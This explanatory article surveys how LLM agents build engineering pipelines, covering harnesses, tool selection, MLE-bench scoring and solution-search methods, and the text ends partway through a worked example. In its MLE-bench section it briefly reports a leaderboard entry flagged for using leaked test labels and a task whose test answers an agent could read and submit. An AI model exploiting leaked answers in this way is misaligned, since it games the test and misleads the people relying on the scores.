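# How LLM agents automate engineering pipelines, and where they become unreliable

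## What it means for an agent to build a pipeline

An engineering pipeline is a chain of processing steps that turns raw input into a required result. A weather service uses one to turn satellite readings into a forecast, and a chip designer uses one to turn a circuit description into a layout. Engineers have mostly built pipelines by hand, one application at a time. Since about 2023, researchers have handed more and more of that work to agents. In these systems, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes code, runs it, reads the output and tries again. The best agents now win medals in more than half of the past data science competitions that serve as their main test. They also fail in ways that are hard to predict, and the same agent can do well in one run and badly in the next.

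### A small example: counting nuclei

Suppose a laboratory has a few hundred microscope images of tissue and needs the number of cell nuclei in each. An engineer might build this pipeline:

1. Denoise the image with a filter.
2. Run a pre-trained segmentation model, meaning a neural network that somebody else has already trained to outline objects in images.
3. Remove every object below some minimum area.
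4. Count the objects that remain.

Even here, the engineer has several decisions to make. The choice of model matters because some segmentation models were trained on images of fluorescent cells on a dark background and do poorly on stained tissue. The order of steps is partly fixed, since small objects can't be removed until the model has outlined them, but the engineer may get better results by skipping denoising. The settings also affect the results. If denoising is too weak, the model outlines leftover specks as nuclei, and if it is too strong, two touching nuclei blur into one. A minimum area of 30 pixels may work for images from one microscope but delete half the real nuclei in images from another.

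Finally, the engineer has to check the result, usually against images that someone has counted by hand. A total can be right by accident, for example when the program misses ten nuclei but counts ten specks of dust as nuclei, so a careful engineer also draws the program's outlines over a few images and looks at them.

An agent can take over all of these choices. People still decide what to count, supply the images and the hand counts, pick the score that measures success, and set the time limit.

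### Agent, backbone, harness and action space

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, defines an agent as a computational entity that relies on a language model to select and carry out actions toward a goal, with the outcome of each action informing the next decision. An agent is thus a language model in a loop that chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops.

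An agent consists of a language model, called the backbone, and a harness, which is an ordinary program that supplies the backbone with prompts, tools, memory and any fixed procedure. A tool is a function the backbone can call, such as "run this command" or "read this file". The backbone can only produce text, so it calls a tool by writing the tool's name and inputs in an agreed format. The harness detects the request, runs the function and adds the output to the text the backbone receives next.

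On the nuclei job, a run might go like this. The agent lists the folder, opens three images and picks a segmentation model. Its first script crashes because the images have 16 bits per pixel and the model takes 8, so the agent converts them and runs the script again. The counts come out 20% too high. The agent plots the areas of the objects, finds many tiny ones and raises the minimum area, and the error falls to 6%. After a few more attempts, it submits the best version.

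Harnesses vary greatly in size. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) presents a deliberately small one called Malena, a single long session in which the backbone can read files, write files and run commands. The backbone also has a few tools for submitting an answer, checking the remaining time and managing background jobs. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger harness that keeps a population of candidate solutions and uses eight agents, each with its own graphics processor (GPU), to modify or combine them.

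An agent's action space is the set of things it can do at each step. A narrow action space might let the agent pick one of six segmentation models from a list. A wide one lets it write and run any code, including code that installs a seventh model or implements a new filter.

Brilliantov and colleagues compared two widths, which they call Chat and Oneshot. In Chat, the backbone receives the task and a summary of the data and must reply with a complete script. The harness runs the script and returns the error message if it crashes. In Oneshot, the same backbone works in a folder containing the data, where it can open files and run code any number of times. Both settings had a six-hour limit. The frontier backbones, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, did far better in Oneshot, and this was the largest effect in the study.

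### The task, stated formally

Write $s$ for a solution, meaning a complete program such as a Python script, and $S$ for the set of all possible solutions. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, give the goal as

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in S} h(s)$$

where $h$ assigns each program a score, for instance its accuracy.

The difficulty is that there are really two versions of $h$. The one people care about is $h_{\text{test}}$, the score on test data whose answers the agent never sees. The agent cannot compute it. What it has is training data, from which its models learn, and validation data, labelled examples that it holds back from training to estimate how well a program works. An agent that tries solutions $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and trusts its validation scores therefore submits

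$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s_i} h_{\text{val}}(s_i)$$

and receives the grade $h_{\text{test}}(\hat{s})$.

Suppose the laboratory has hand counts for 200 images. It withholds 50 from the agent as test data, and the agent trains or adjusts its pipeline on 120 and validates it on the other 30. The score could be the negative of the average counting error, so that higher is better. If the agent tries a hundred minimum areas and keeps the one that scores best on those 30 images, part of its apparent success is luck, so the validation score will tend to overstate the submission's accuracy.

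It also matters whether the agent's own script computes $h_{\text{val}}$. In MLE-STAR, the script under evaluation handles every step from splitting the data to computing its own validation score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead split the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. A separate program does the scoring, and the agent does not see the labels in either 10% set.

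All of this assumes that a single number can capture success. Hambardzumyan and colleagues themselves note that in many research settings it can't or shouldn't, and the same is surely true of much engineering.

### Four ways to automate the work

The oldest option is a fixed script. An engineer makes every choice once, and the computer repeats those choices on each image. This takes little compute and is predictable. But if the laboratory switches to a microscope with half the magnification, the minimum area will be wrong, and the script will keep running without an error message.

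Classical automated machine learning, or AutoML, leaves some of the choices to an optimiser. The engineer defines a search space, perhaps four denoising filters at five strengths, six segmentation models and ten minimum areas, and the optimiser searches the 1,200 combinations for a good one. Auto-WEKA, TPOT and AutoGluon are well-known systems of this type. Nam and colleagues point out that defining the space often takes domain expertise. The optimiser also can't try anything outside that space. For example, if every image has a scale bar in the corner and the segmentation models outline it as a nucleus, none of the 1,200 pipelines will crop it out.

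In a hand-designed workflow, a person fixes the sequence of model calls and checks, and a language model fills in the steps. Liu, Abulawi and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications*, built one to predict critical heat flux from roughly 25,000 measurements. Critical heat flux is the limit at which heat transfer from a nuclear fuel rod's surface degrades significantly. A supervising model requests three scripts in a set order, to define, train and evaluate a neural network. When a script crashes, another model receives the script with its error log and repairs it repeatedly until it runs. The published algorithm reacts only to crashes and has no branch for a script that runs but makes poor predictions.

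Liu and colleagues then gave the same job to an agent that chooses its own steps, from the first inspection of the data to the final evaluation. On the nuclei images, such an agent could find the scale bar and crop it out, but it could also spend six hours retraining a segmentation model that already worked well.

The line between a workflow and an agent is blurry, and researchers use "agent" for both. MLE-STAR calls its system an agent, but the overall procedure is fixed in advance: search the web for suitable models, write a first solution, test which block of code matters most, refine that block, and eventually combine several solutions. By the definitions used here, it is mostly a hand-designed workflow. AIRA2 is a hybrid in which a fixed evolutionary search runs agents that choose their own steps.

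Ge and colleagues summarise a 2024 guide from the AI company Anthropic, which recommends trying a single model call first. A predefined workflow suits a job whose subtasks are known beforehand, while an autonomous agent makes more sense when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

### MLE-bench

Comparing these approaches requires many tasks with objective scores, and in machine learning these usually come from *MLE-bench*. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) assembled it at OpenAI from competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. They began with 5,673 completed competitions and kept 75, covering text, images, audio, tables and other data. They rated 22 as low complexity, meaning an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training time. They rated another 38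 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high (more than ten hours).

Each task comes with a description, a dataset, grading code and a snapshot of the human leaderboard. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret even after a competition closes, so Chan and colleagues had to make new test sets from part of the public training data, typically a tenth. The agents' test is therefore slightly different from the one the humans took. Agents also have newer methods than many of those humans had, so a result such as "beats 80% of competitors" is only a rough comparison.

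In the standard set-up of OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, an agent has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one GPU. A validation server checks the file's format but never reveals its score. The rules forbid the agent from writing predictions from its own knowledge or looking up solutions online. The documentation recommends at least three runs per competition because agents' results vary so much.

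The main metric is the medal rate, the share of runs that would have won at least a bronze medal in the original competition. The thresholds follow Kaggle's own:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 places |
| 250–999 | top 100 places | top 50 places | top 10 places, plus one per 500 teams |
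| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 places, plus one per 500 teams |

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) reports that the cutoff for gold is 12th place in a competition with 1,152 teams and 16th in one with 3,330.

The other common metric is percentile rank, the share of human entries that score worse than the agent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues calculate it as

$$P = \frac{N - R}{N - 1} \times 100$$

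for an agent in place $R$ among $N$ entries. A medal can mean quite different percentile ranks. With 50 teams, 20th place earns bronze at a percentile rank of about 61. With 1,152 teams, bronze takes 115th place, a percentile rank of about 90. Medals also hide progress on hard tasks, since an agent that climbs from the 5th percentile to the 55th may still win nothing. Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer percentile rank partly for this reason.

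Three 24-hour runs of each of the 75 tasks take 5,400 hours of computing, even with one GPU per run. Many researchers therefore use a 30-task subset that OpenAI chose for the GPT-5 system card (the model's safety and capability report). It has 5 low-, 20 medium- and 5 high-complexity tasks, so it is considerably harder than the other popular subset, MLE-bench Lite, which has 22 low-complexity tasks.

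In one of the 30 tasks, which closely resembles the nuclei job, competitors outline glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, in images of tissue. The original preparation script copied the correct outlines for the test images into the folder that the agent can read, so an agent could get a near-perfect score by submitting them. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired this task and three others, and replaced one more for licensing reasons. OpenAI has postponed its own repairs to avoid invalidating earlier results. As a result, scores reported for "30 tasks" in two papers can come from slightly different tests.

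The best agent in the 2024 paper won medals in 16.9% of competitions. On 15 April 2026, the top entry on OpenAI's leaderboard for all 75 competitions was Disarray, dated 3 February 2026, with 77.8%, but it is flagged for using leaked test labels. The best unflagged entries, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, are both from early 2026 and scored 61.3%. All three entries ran on language models from 2025, so their scores are probably lower than what an agent could achieve at the end of 2026.

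On the 30-task subset, the leader depends on the metric. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reported in March 2026 that AIRA2 reached a mean percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours, compared with 72.7 for CobraAgent. CobraAgent had the higher medal rate, 78.9% to 72.2%, and used one GPU while AIRA2 used eight. In October 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues reported a medal rate of 62.5% for Malena with the open-weight model GLM 5.2, but they used the repaired tasks, so this result is hard to compare with the other two. *Praxist* (2026) covers a local run of all 75 competitions and doesn't compare its results with the public leaderboard because the run conventions differ.

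OpenAI has itself moved to a new version, MLE-Bench Revised, which it introduced in the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. The new version has 72 problems. It keeps the most informative of the old tasks and replaces the rest with competitions from 2025 and 2026. Agents may now see their test score on up to three submissions, and their percentile rank is based on strong machine-made solutions instead of the human leaderboard.

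## How agents choose tools and models and order the steps

An agent can only build a pipeline from the actions its harness allows. If the harness for the nuclei job only lets the agent choose a segmentation model, the agent can't remove small objects, even if it has worked out that they inflate the count. With a Python interpreter, it could remove them in one line, but it could also overwrite the hand counts by mistake. Most harnesses use one of three action spaces or a mixture of them.

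### Three action spaces

The narrowest option is a list of pre-trained models, each with a text description. The backbone replies with the name of a model and the file to run it on, and the harness runs it. An agent can chain the listed models in any order, but it can't specify anything that happens between them, such as a minimum area, a conversion from 16 bits to 8, or a second attempt with weaker denoising. The agent can make only a few kinds of errors. It can pick an unsuitable model, put the models in an order that makes no sense, or name a model that isn't on the list. The harness can catch the last of these at once.

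Typed function calls give the agent more control. Each tool has a schema that lists its inputs and their types. For example, `remove_small_objects` might take an image file and a whole number called `min_area`. The agent can now set the minimum area, and the harness can reject the word "thirty" before anything runs. But a schema doesn't check whether 30 pixels suits this microscope, so the agent can now make a valid call with a bad value. The agent also can't do anything that no tool covers. It normally makes a separate call for each step on each image, so four steps on 300 images take 1,200 calls unless the tools accept whole folders.

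Many typed tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a program, called a server, to offer tools. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness requests tool definitions from each server, puts them in the prompt with the user's request, and then passes each of the backbone's calls to the right server. Connecting $M$ agent frameworks to $N$ tools used to take roughly $M \times N$ adapters, and MCP cuts this to $M + N$. MCP standardises the format of a call but not its meaning, so two servers can both offer a tool called `segment`, and one may return outlines while the other returns a single number.

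The widest action space is free code with a shell, a text interface for running commands on a computer. The agent can now write loops and conditions, and is limited mainly by memory, time, and whether the machine has internet access. Brilliantov and colleagues compared Oneshot with Chat and found that strong backbones benefit greatly from this freedom. But anything that can go wrong in a program can now go wrong in the pipeline. A crash is harmless because the agent sees it, but a script that silently skips every file it can't read will still print a count, so the agent may not notice that files are missing.

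### HuggingGPT and the thin description

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential system of the first kind. It chooses from hundreds of models on Hugging Face, a website where people share pre-trained models. The system is built on ChatGPT and handles each request in four stages: it plans the tasks, selects a model for each, runs the models, and summarises the results.

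In the planning stage, the backbone breaks the request into tasks drawn from 24 permitted types, such as segmentation, object detection or translation. For each task it fills in the type, an identifier, the identifiers of any tasks that must finish first, and the inputs. The result is a dependency graph in which each task is a node and an arrow runs from task $i$ to task $j$ if $j$ needs the output of $i$. The arrows can't form a cycle, because no task in the cycle could start. The tasks can run in any order consistent with the arrows, and tasks with no path between them can run at the same time.

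Suppose a user asks HuggingGPT to denoise `tissue.png`, count the nuclei and describe the image. The plan would probably look like this:

| Identifier | Task type | Must wait for | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | image-to-image | nothing | `tissue.png` |
| 1 | segmentation | task 0 | output of task 0 |
| 2 | image-to-text | nothing | `tissue.png` |

Tasks 0 and 2 can start together. Two steps of the engineer's pipeline are missing, because none of the 24 task types removes objects below a minimum area or counts the rest. The backbone would have to count the objects from the segmentation output when it writes its summary. In a demonstration by Shen and colleagues, the system handled a request to count objects similarly. An object detector found them, and ChatGPT reported the number. This approach is reasonable for five objects but much less so for four hundred touching nuclei.

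Selecting models is harder. HuggingGPT discards every model of the wrong task type, ranks the rest by downloads, and gives the backbone LLM the descriptions of the top few as a multiple-choice question. Popular models for outlining cars and pedestrians could easily fill this shortlist and exclude every model for outlining nuclei.

Suppose two nucleus models make the shortlist, both accurately described as "segments cell nuclei in microscope images". One was trained on images of fluorescent cells and the other on images of stained tissue, and only the second will work on the laboratory's images. Even a description that mentions the stain may leave out the magnification. An engineer would run both models on ten hand-counted images and keep the better one. HuggingGPT picks a model from its description, runs it and reports the result without such a comparison. MLE-STAR, which searches the web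 for models, does score the candidates it finds.

Three human experts judged HuggingGPT on 130 requests, with GPT-3.5 as the backbone. 91% of its plans could run, but only 78% were a sensible response to the request. For model selection, 94% of the choices could run and 84% were sensible. The final answer satisfied the request 63% of the time, close to the product of the two rates for sensible choices (78% × 84% ≈ 66%). On 46 harder requests, GPT-4 got 41% of the sequences and 58% of the branching plans right, judged against plans written by people. These planning scores cover only the task types, not the inputs. Both GPT models are now very old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the gap between plans that run and plans that make sense has persisted.

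### Planning ahead, deciding step by step, or writing a program

HuggingGPT fixes its whole plan before it runs anything. Write $G$ for the goal, $D$ for the data, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ for what the agent observes afterwards. A system that plans everything first chooses

$$(a_1, \dots, a_T) = \pi(G, D)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing. This has real advantages. A person can read the plan before it costs anything, independent tasks can run in parallel, and the backbone doesn't need a new call for each step. But the plan rests on guesses about results that don't exist yet. If the segmentation model rejects 16-bit images, the plan has no branch for that.

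ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the opposite choice. The backbone writes a short piece of reasoning, takes one action, reads the result, and only then reasons about the next action:

$$a_{t+1} = \pi(G, D, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t)$$

In the nuclei example, the agent raised the minimum area only after its counts came out too high, and no plan made in advance could have contained the right number. But every step needs another model call, and the backbone has to reread a growing history each time, which becomes slow and expensive for 300 images.

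A program can combine the two. The agent writes the steps down in advance, but includes conditions that depend on results:

```python
for path in images:
    image = to_8_bit(read(path))
    mask = segment(denoise(image), model="stained_tissue")
    if share_touching(mask) > 0.2:
        mask = segment(image, model="stained_tissue")
    counts[path] = count(remove_small_objects(mask, min_area=30))
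```

If denoising has blurred too many nuclei together, the program segments the original image instead. It makes this choice for each image without calling the backbone again. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) counts each tool call and the reasoning after it as one turn with ordinary MCP, while an agent that writes code can run all the tools it needs in a single turn. However, a mistake in the program can affect all 300 images before the agent sees any of them. In practice, a coding agent can limit this risk by using ReAct's loop with programs as the actions, running a short program on a few images, looking at the output and revising.

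Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ToolBottleneckBench*, measured how much it helps to take repetitive calls away from the backbone. In some of their synthetic office tasks, an agent has to make 30 calls to follow a chain of records, each pointing to the next. Backbones that made every call themselves almost always ran out of their budget of 128,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). When an ordinary program followed the chain instead, success rose by 97 percentage points and token use fell by more than four fifths. However, the chain was simple and a person wrote the program, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would write a correct one.

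### NEXUS: composing brain-imaging operations in code

NEXUS has to write its own programs. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist*, gave it raw brain scans and asked for a complete pipeline ending in a trained classifier. One task was to detect ADHD from scans of brain activity, and the other was to detect Alzheimer's disease from scans of brain structure. Brain-imaging researchers use several competing software packages, including FSL, AFNI and ANTs, whose interfaces and intermediate files don't work well together.

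Han and colleagues therefore wrapped the common operations in Python functions that they call primitives. Each one has the form

$$p : (x, \theta) \to (x', r)$$

where $x$ is the input file, $\theta$ the settings, $x'$ the output file and $r$ any other result, such as a quality score. For skull stripping, $x$ is a scan of the whole head and $x'$ a scan of the brain alone. A supervising agent hands each job to one of four specialist agents. Before a specialist starts, a separate model call reads the names and short descriptions of its primitives and picks the relevant ones, and only their full schemas go into the prompt. The specialist then writes a program that combines them. It also has a shell, so NEXUS mixes typed functions with free code.

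NEXUS can test tools instead of relying on their descriptions. In one run on the Alzheimer's data, it processed ten people's scans using ANTs for skull stripping, and two failed its quality checks. It then tried AFNI, and eight of the ten failed, mostly because AFNI had cut away too much. The agent kept ANTs and processed the remaining scans. Both tools would fit the description "removes the skull", so the agent could hardly have predicted the difference from the descriptions alone.

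A trial tests both the tool and the agent's use of it. In a run on the ADHD data, all ten scans processed with FSL failed to line up with the standard brain template. FSL is a mature package that many laboratories use for this purpose, so the agent had probably set it up badly. Trials also did not always lead to the same choice. Across five runs on the ADHD data, NEXUS delivered a pipeline based on AFNI twice and one based on fMRIPrep, a standard preprocessing workflow, three times.

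To find out which parts of the design mattered, Han and colleagues removed them one at a time. Each version had five runs per dataset, with 20 people's scans and a limit of 12 hours:

| Version | Finished, ADHD | Finished, Alzheimer's | Errors, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 11 |
| All primitives described in the prompt | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 38 |
| No primitives, only low-level commands and the agent's own code | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 89 |
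| Direct tool calls instead of programs | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 54 |

All ten runs with direct tool calls hit the time limit, partly because separate calls tend to run one after another, while a program can process many people's scans in parallel. Runs with free code but no primitives did almost as badly, so in this specialised field the agent needed both to write programs and to have reliable functions to use in them. The agent ran on GPT-5.2, and a current model might handle the low-level commands better. In the published records, one run without primitives and one without programs have identical token counts and costs, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error, though that would not be enough to change the overall pattern.

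### What happens as the number of tools grows

In NEXUS, describing every primitive in the prompt more than tripled the number of errors, though all the runs still finished. Other measurements of this effect vary widely. *From REST to MCP* (2025) cites an earlier study in which performance fell by 7% to 85% as the tool catalogue grew. Much of the variation seems to arise because a longer list of tools can do harm in several unrelated ways.

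The simplest problem is that tool definitions can exceed the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Li and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba Cloud, tried to fit their company's tools into the windows of several models. Gemini 3 Flash, with a window of a million tokens, had room for 774 tools, and Claude Opus 4.5, with 200,000, had room for 125. One of the company's security services alone has more than 921. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), an agent that received every definition solved nine of ten tasks with either 42 or 200 tools, but none with 2,000, because the definitions no longer fit.

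Giving an agent more tools can leave its model without enough output tokens to answer. Xu and colleagues ran 21 combinations of model and harness on identical tasks while varying the number of visible tools. Going from 8 to 128 tools lowered success by 17.5 points, or by 12.3 if the harness hid the irrelevant tools after the first useful call. But their harness cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, and for many models that limit included reasoning. With 128 tools visible, some models reached the limit before making a single call. In the six combinations most affected, raising the limit sixteenfold shrank the loss from 43.7 points to 2.7. The eight combinations that never reached the original limit lost almost nothing when tools were added.

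So the limit on answer length caused a good part of the drop that seemed to come from having too many tools in that experiment, but not all of it, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18 points while hardly ever hitting the limit. The test also made choosing tools easier by telling the agent how to recognise the right ones by a label in the request. Real catalogues rarely come with such a label.

Similar tools cause a different problem. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific analysis of natural hazards and other Earth systems, agents with six basic tools, one of which ran Python, scored 9.8 points higher than agents with the full catalogue of 170. The larger catalogue offered several plausible ways to do the same analysis, with different assumptions about units or averaging, so an agent could take numbers from two tools and wrongly treat them as comparable. The score didn't fall steadily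 as the catalogue grew, so the number of tools can't fully explain the gap. *SPRING-5* (2026) is consistent with this. It uses deliberately dissimilar tools, and a faulty tool description hurt agents' performance just as much with one tool available as with ten.

The usual remedy is to search the catalogue first and show the backbone only a shortlist. This saves room but can hide the tool that the task needs. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, tested both sides of this trade-off on 150 tasks with a catalogue of 1,168 tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt:

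| Tools the agent sees | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | MiniMax M3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small set that includes the right ones | 37.3 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 54.0 |
| 8 found by search | 21.3 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 30.7 |
| 32 found by search | 28.7 | 34.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| All 1,168 | not tested | not tested | 36.0 | not tested |

MiniMax M3 did better with all 1,168 tools in its prompt than with a shortlist of eight, though each figure is uncertain by about 8 points. Missing a needed tool apparently hurt the model more than a crowded prompt did, although the full list made each request at least ten times as long.

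Whether a shortlist works therefore depends mostly on the search. In Xu and colleagues' largest catalogue, with 2,048 functions, a plain keyword search put all the required tools on the shortlist only 19% of the time. A search that first chose the right service and then ranked its tools did so 78% of the time. Li and colleagues report that their search finds the right tool among its top 15 suggestions 98% of the time in catalogues of about a thousand tools, but they are describing their own company's product. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), every method tested with a small backbone model became less accurate as the library grew from 4,000 tools to 16,000.

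A fallback also helps when the search for tools fails. One system in *Beyond Plain MCP* shortlisted tools and let the agent request more without limit. With 2,000 tools, it solved 40% of the tasks and used 370,000 tokens per task. A revised version allowed at most two further requests and made the agent retry by writing code against the whole catalogue. It solved 90% of the tasks with 34,000 tokens per task. The comparison used only ten tasks, with one run of each, so the exact percentages mean little, but a tenfold reduction in tokens is unlikely to be due to chance.

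### Wrong tool, wrong arguments, wrong order

In a failed run, the agent may have chosen the wrong tool, given the right tool the wrong arguments, or made the right calls in the wrong order. On the nuclei job, it might choose the fluorescence model, set the minimum area to 300 instead of 30, or denoise the image after segmenting it. These errors need different remedies, but few benchmarks count them separately.

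Malformed calls have become rare. *MCP-Bench* (2025) found that even mid-sized models used valid tool names and followed the schemas more than 95% of the time. But valid calls were not always good ones. The best models of 2025 scored around 0.7 or higher on separate 0-to-1 scales for choice of tool and accuracy of arguments, and weaker ones scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

For small models, arguments are the bigger problem. *MCP-Flow* (2025) scored single calls to tools on servers that were absent from its training data:

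| Model | Right tool | Arguments in the right format | Passes the strictest check of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolACE-8B, a model specialised in tool use | 71.6% | 38.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-4B after training on MCP-Flow's data | 97.0% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

Training nearly eliminated wrong tool choices, but about a third of the calls still failed the strictest check. Frontier models surely do better on single calls.

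Agents seem to confuse tools with similar names less often than one might expect. Kamiński and colleagues gave 24 models the tools each task needed plus eight distractors, four of which had the same name as a tool on another server. The models called the right tool on the wrong server in only 0.2% of runs. On tasks built around a single look-alike tool, they succeeded in all three attempts about 40% of the time. That figure fell to about 14% on tasks that required choosing among servers and combining several steps.

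Ordering errors are the hardest of the three to count because most pipelines have several correct orders. Kamiński and colleagues therefore require one step to come before another only if the second depends on the first. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) tests order using what it calls premature tools, such as one that updates a calendar event before the agent has looked up the event's identifier. A harness can block that call because a required input is missing, but it can't easily block denoising after segmentation if both tools just accept an image file. Han and colleagues recorded a subtler error in NEXUS's error log, where an agent excluded people with poor scans and then included them again at a later stage.

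Automatic labels for these errors can also mislead. Xu and colleagues' grader checks a run's requirements in a fixed order and records the first one the agent missed. It attributed 849 failures to tool selection, but in all of them the agent had made no tool call, usually because the harness had cut off its response. Li and colleagues also saw missing calls at Alibaba Cloud, where the share of requests that ended without one rose from 8% to 19% as the number of tools grew. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic's research assistant kept missing information that was easy to find. Its developers couldn't tell whether the cause was poor queries, a bad choice of sources or broken tools until they began recording each step of the runs.

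For the strongest models, making tool calls may no longer be the main difficulty. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which uses real MCP servers, the top three models passed between 78% and 82% of the tasks. Some of the weakest models often called no tools, but across all models, nearly two thirds of the diagnosed failures were "cognitive", meaning errors in the agent's reasoning rather than in its tool calls.

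## How agents revise their own solutions

On the nuclei job, the agent's first working script overcounted by 20%, and a few revisions brought the error down to 6%. For each revision, the agent chose an earlier script and changed it. The rule for choosing the script is the search policy, and the procedure for changing it is an operator. A simple search policy picks the script with the lowest error, and a simple operator prompts the backbone for one improvement.

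Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, describe the whole process as a search through a graph. Each node is a script, and an arrow runs from a script to each of its revisions. Five components define the search:

- a fitness function, which estimates how good a script is, usually from its validation score
- a selection policy, which picks the script or scripts to work on
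- a set of operators
- an operator policy, which decides which operator to apply
- a termination rule, such as a 24-hour limit

Usually only the operators call the backbone, and an ordinary program handles the rest. Some agents, however, have no separate search policy. In Malena, a small harness that Brilliantov and colleagues built, the backbone chooses whether to return to an older script.

### Greedy improvement

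The simplest policy is to keep one script and accept a change only if the score improves:

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s' & \text{if } h_{\text{val}}(s') > h_{\text{val}}(s_t) \\ s_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the revised version of $s_t$. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made this loop popular with a small program called autoresearch, in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. *Autoresearch*, a guide to the code, lists the steps:

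1. The agent reads a file of instructions and thinks of a change, such as a deeper network.
2. It edits the training script and saves the edit with git, a program that records every version of a file.
3. It runs the script and reads the validation score.
4. If the score has improved, it keeps the edit. If not, it restores the previous version.
5. It starts again.

Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, or about one in every 35 experiments. The same 20 changes then sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. The second result is more convincing because the agent had not used the larger model to select the changes.

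A greedy loop rejects any change that raises the error, even if a later change would more than make up for it. Suppose a better segmentation model outlines nuclei more tightly, so the old minimum-area threshold deletes many of them. The error goes up, so the loop restores the old model before the agent can try lowering the threshold. Even so, a greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent in *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison on 18 machine learning research tasks.

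### The solution tree of AIDE

The agent AIDE keeps every script it has written, not just the latest. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes three main operators. Draft writes a short plan and a complete script from scratch. Debug uses the error log to repair a script that crashed. Improve makes exactly one change to a working script, such as a different optimiser, so that the change in score shows the effect of that edit.

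The search policy is a fixed rule. AIDE drafts until it has a set number of initial scripts, debugs if there is a broken script that it hasn't already tried to repair too often, and otherwise improves the best working script. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) adds that AIDE picks at random when several broken scripts qualify. With three initial drafts, a run on the nuclei images might begin like this:

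| Step | Operator | Starting point | New script | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | draft | nothing | A | 20% |
| 2 | draft | nothing | B | crashes |
| 3 | draft | nothing | C | 14% |
| 4 | debug | B | D | 17% |
| 5 | improve | C | E | 15% |
| 6 | improve | C | F | 9% |
| 7 | improve | F | G | 10% |

After step 5 makes things worse, AIDE returns to C and tries something else. It never tries to improve A or D, because C already beats them both. The tree keeps alternatives that the policy will not normally use, so once AIDE has its first drafts, it is still a greedy search.

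AIDE also keeps the prompt short by sending the backbone one script and a summary of the main ideas and scores from earlier attempts, whereas a ReAct agent sends the whole history. The summary may matter little, since Toledo and colleagues found almost the same medal rate when they switched it off.

AIDE achieved the 16.9% medal rate in the original MLE-bench paper, and it still wins few medals with newer backbones. In *MARS* (2026), it won medals in 15.6% of runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, while its share of valid submissions fell from 68.9% to 55.6%. Another agent, Leeroo, won medals in 40.0% of runs with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These later percentages are all multiples of 1/45, so the test was probably three runs of the 15 high-complexity tasks, and the medal rates aren't comparable with the original 16.9%.

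### Tree search with an upper-confidence rule

A search policy can also give neglected branches a bonus. Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go, does this with a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds for trees). Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Master*, apply it to scripts. The search starts at the root of the tree and repeatedly moves to the child $v$ with the highest value of

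$$\text{UCT}(v) = \frac{Q_v}{N_v} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_v}}$$

where $N_v$ is the number of visits to $v$, $Q_v$ is the total reward from those visits, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to its parent. The first term is the average reward so far. The second is large for a script with few visits and shrinks as the visits accumulate. The constant $C$ sets the size of the bonus.

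When the search reaches a script it can still expand, it applies an operator, runs the new script and calculates a reward. *ArchPilot* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes its reward rule from ML-Master. A script that fails gets −1, while a working script gets one point, plus another if it fixes a bug and another if it improves the score. The search then adds the reward to $Q$ and one visit to $N$ for every script on the path back to the root.

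Suppose a parent has had 10 visits. Child A has had 8 of them with a total reward of 12, and child B has had 2 with a total reward of 2. With $C = 1$:

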